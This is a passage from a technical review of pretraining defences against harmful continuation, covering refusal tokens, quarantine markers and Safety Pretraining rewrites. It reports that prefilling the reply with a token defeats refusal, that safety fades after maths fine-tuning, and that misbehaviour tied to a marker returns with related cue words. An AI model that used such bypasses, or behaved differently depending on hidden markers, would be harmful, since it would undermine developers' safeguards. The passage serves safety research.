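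Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody supplies the token. The table shows the share of questions that two models refused. The hazardous questions come from WMDP-Bio, and the harmless ones cover general knowledge outside science.

| Where the token appears | Qwen, hazardous | Qwen, harmless | Llama, hazardous | Llama, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 86.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 0.5% |
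| In the user's question | 88.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| In the question, but split into ordinary characters | 97.3% | 2.9% | 100% | 21.8% |
| At the start of the model's reply | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Typing the token doesn't help a user get hazardous answers, and it makes the Llama model refuse almost everything. But anyone who can place the token at the start of the reply gets those answers. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the company running the model controls the start of the reply and that users don't have the weights. These assumptions exclude the openly released base models that most need protection built in during pretraining. All of these tests began with a question, so they don't show what the model does after a harmful passage with no token.

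Behaviour tied to a marker can also appear without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a context named by a quarantine marker. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, always with the marker in its instructions. Without the marker, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no such documents. With the marker, its level of misbehaviour was about the same as the other model's.

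Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21% to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. If a loosely related word can have this effect, a pasted harmful passage might too, because it resembles the text the marker accompanied in training. The method also failed on a 30-billion-parameter model, gave mixed results on one with 550 billion, and made the 120-billion-parameter model worse when given six times as many documents. An ordinary instruction to behave badly, used during fine-tuning and then removed, worked at least as well on average.

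### Changing what comes next

A developer can also write better follow-on text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did something close to this on a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 so that each sentence was safe when read alone. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

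The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained by adding one kind of text at a time. All the models then had ordinary safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school maths, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
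| Pages with score 0 only | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 23.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having seen unsafe text. Each addition after that improved the model. The results also show why the developer should test a model after further fine-tuning. Directly after safety training, the models with unfiltered and fully changed pretraining text looked almost equally safe, with unsafe output rates of 1.6% and 0.7%. Before any safety training, the rates were 44.1% and 28.8% on a test that asked the models to complete harmful text instead of answering requests.

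Maini and colleagues' best result, 8.3%, also required scattering a warning token through harmful pages, at 5% of positions, and changing how text is generated. During generation, the system looks one token ahead and discards the half of its candidate continuations that make the warning token most probable. This works only if the model has learned to predict the warning token, so here the loss must include it. This filtering also slows generation, and people who download the weights can turn it off.

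None of these additions places an objection after an actual harmful passage, because the rewritten pages remove the harm and the refusals follow requests. A developer could combine the approach with a loss mask by keeping the harmful passage as masked context and replacing the next sentence with an objection, an explanation or a change of subject. This would extend Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which uses the same kind of loss, to pretraining.

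The odds rule suggests that this could work even with a weak classifier. Suppose the developer replaces the next sentence after 500 of the 1,000 harmful sentences in the worked example. Among the other 500 next sentences, a classifier with recall 0.9 leaves 40 harmful and 100 harmless ones in the loss. The continuation rate is then 40/640, or 0.06, compared with 0.29 under the mask alone. With recall 0.5, the rate is 0.25, compared with 0.67. This remedy only requires the developer to find the first harmful passage, whereas most others depend on finding the harmful replies.

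The extra work is in writing the text. Maini and colleagues used a model with eight billion parameters to generate 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages. The objections would also have to vary, or the model might learn a stock phrase. Some of the text should carry out a task without objecting, such as classifying the passage for a moderator, because otherwise the model could start lecturing people who paste in harmful text for good reasons. Maini and colleagues found no increase in needless refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, but they didn't test pasted passages.

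### How the remedies compare

In the table, "inferred" marks effects that follow from the odds rule or from related experiments and that nobody has measured on harmful text.

| Remedy | Start rate | Continuation rate | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Falls (inferred) | Falls if the mask removes harmful replies faster than harmless ones (inferred) | Fewer tokens to learn from | Moderate for medical text, indirect for toxicity |
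| Margin after each span | Little change (inferred) | Little change, but less practice in continuing (inferred) | Loses rebuttals | None |
| Mask to the end of the document | Falls (inferred) | Same as cutting the document short (follows from the loss) | Loses all later text and any benefit of reading the harm | None needed for the equivalence |
| Token removal | Falls (inferred) | Probably falls (inferred) | Weaker recognition of kinds of harm | Strong for medical knowledge, indirect for toxicity |
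| Dropping harmful text | Falls | Falls, but stays high | Loses harmless text, can make refusals less precise | Moderate, from small models |
| Unlikelihood loss | Small direct effect (inferred) | Falls for stock phrases, less for varied harm (inferred) | Worse prediction of similar harmless text | Weak, average toxicity only |
| Penalty on influential tokens | Falls about sixteenfold | Falls about eighteenfold in mid-sentence tests | Scoring the corpus, slightly higher perplexity | Moderate, from one study |
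| Masking surprising text | Unclear | Could rise (inferred) | Masks unusual harmless text | None for harm |
| Marker left out in use | Falls after suitable fine-tuning | Unclear, may return with related cues (inferred) | Needs control of the marker, and of the weights for some methods | Moderate for questions, none for harmful passages |
| Rewritten text and refusals | Falls, measured as answers to harmful requests | Probably falls if objections follow harmful passages (inferred) | Generating billions of tokens | Moderate for requests, none for the combination with a mask |
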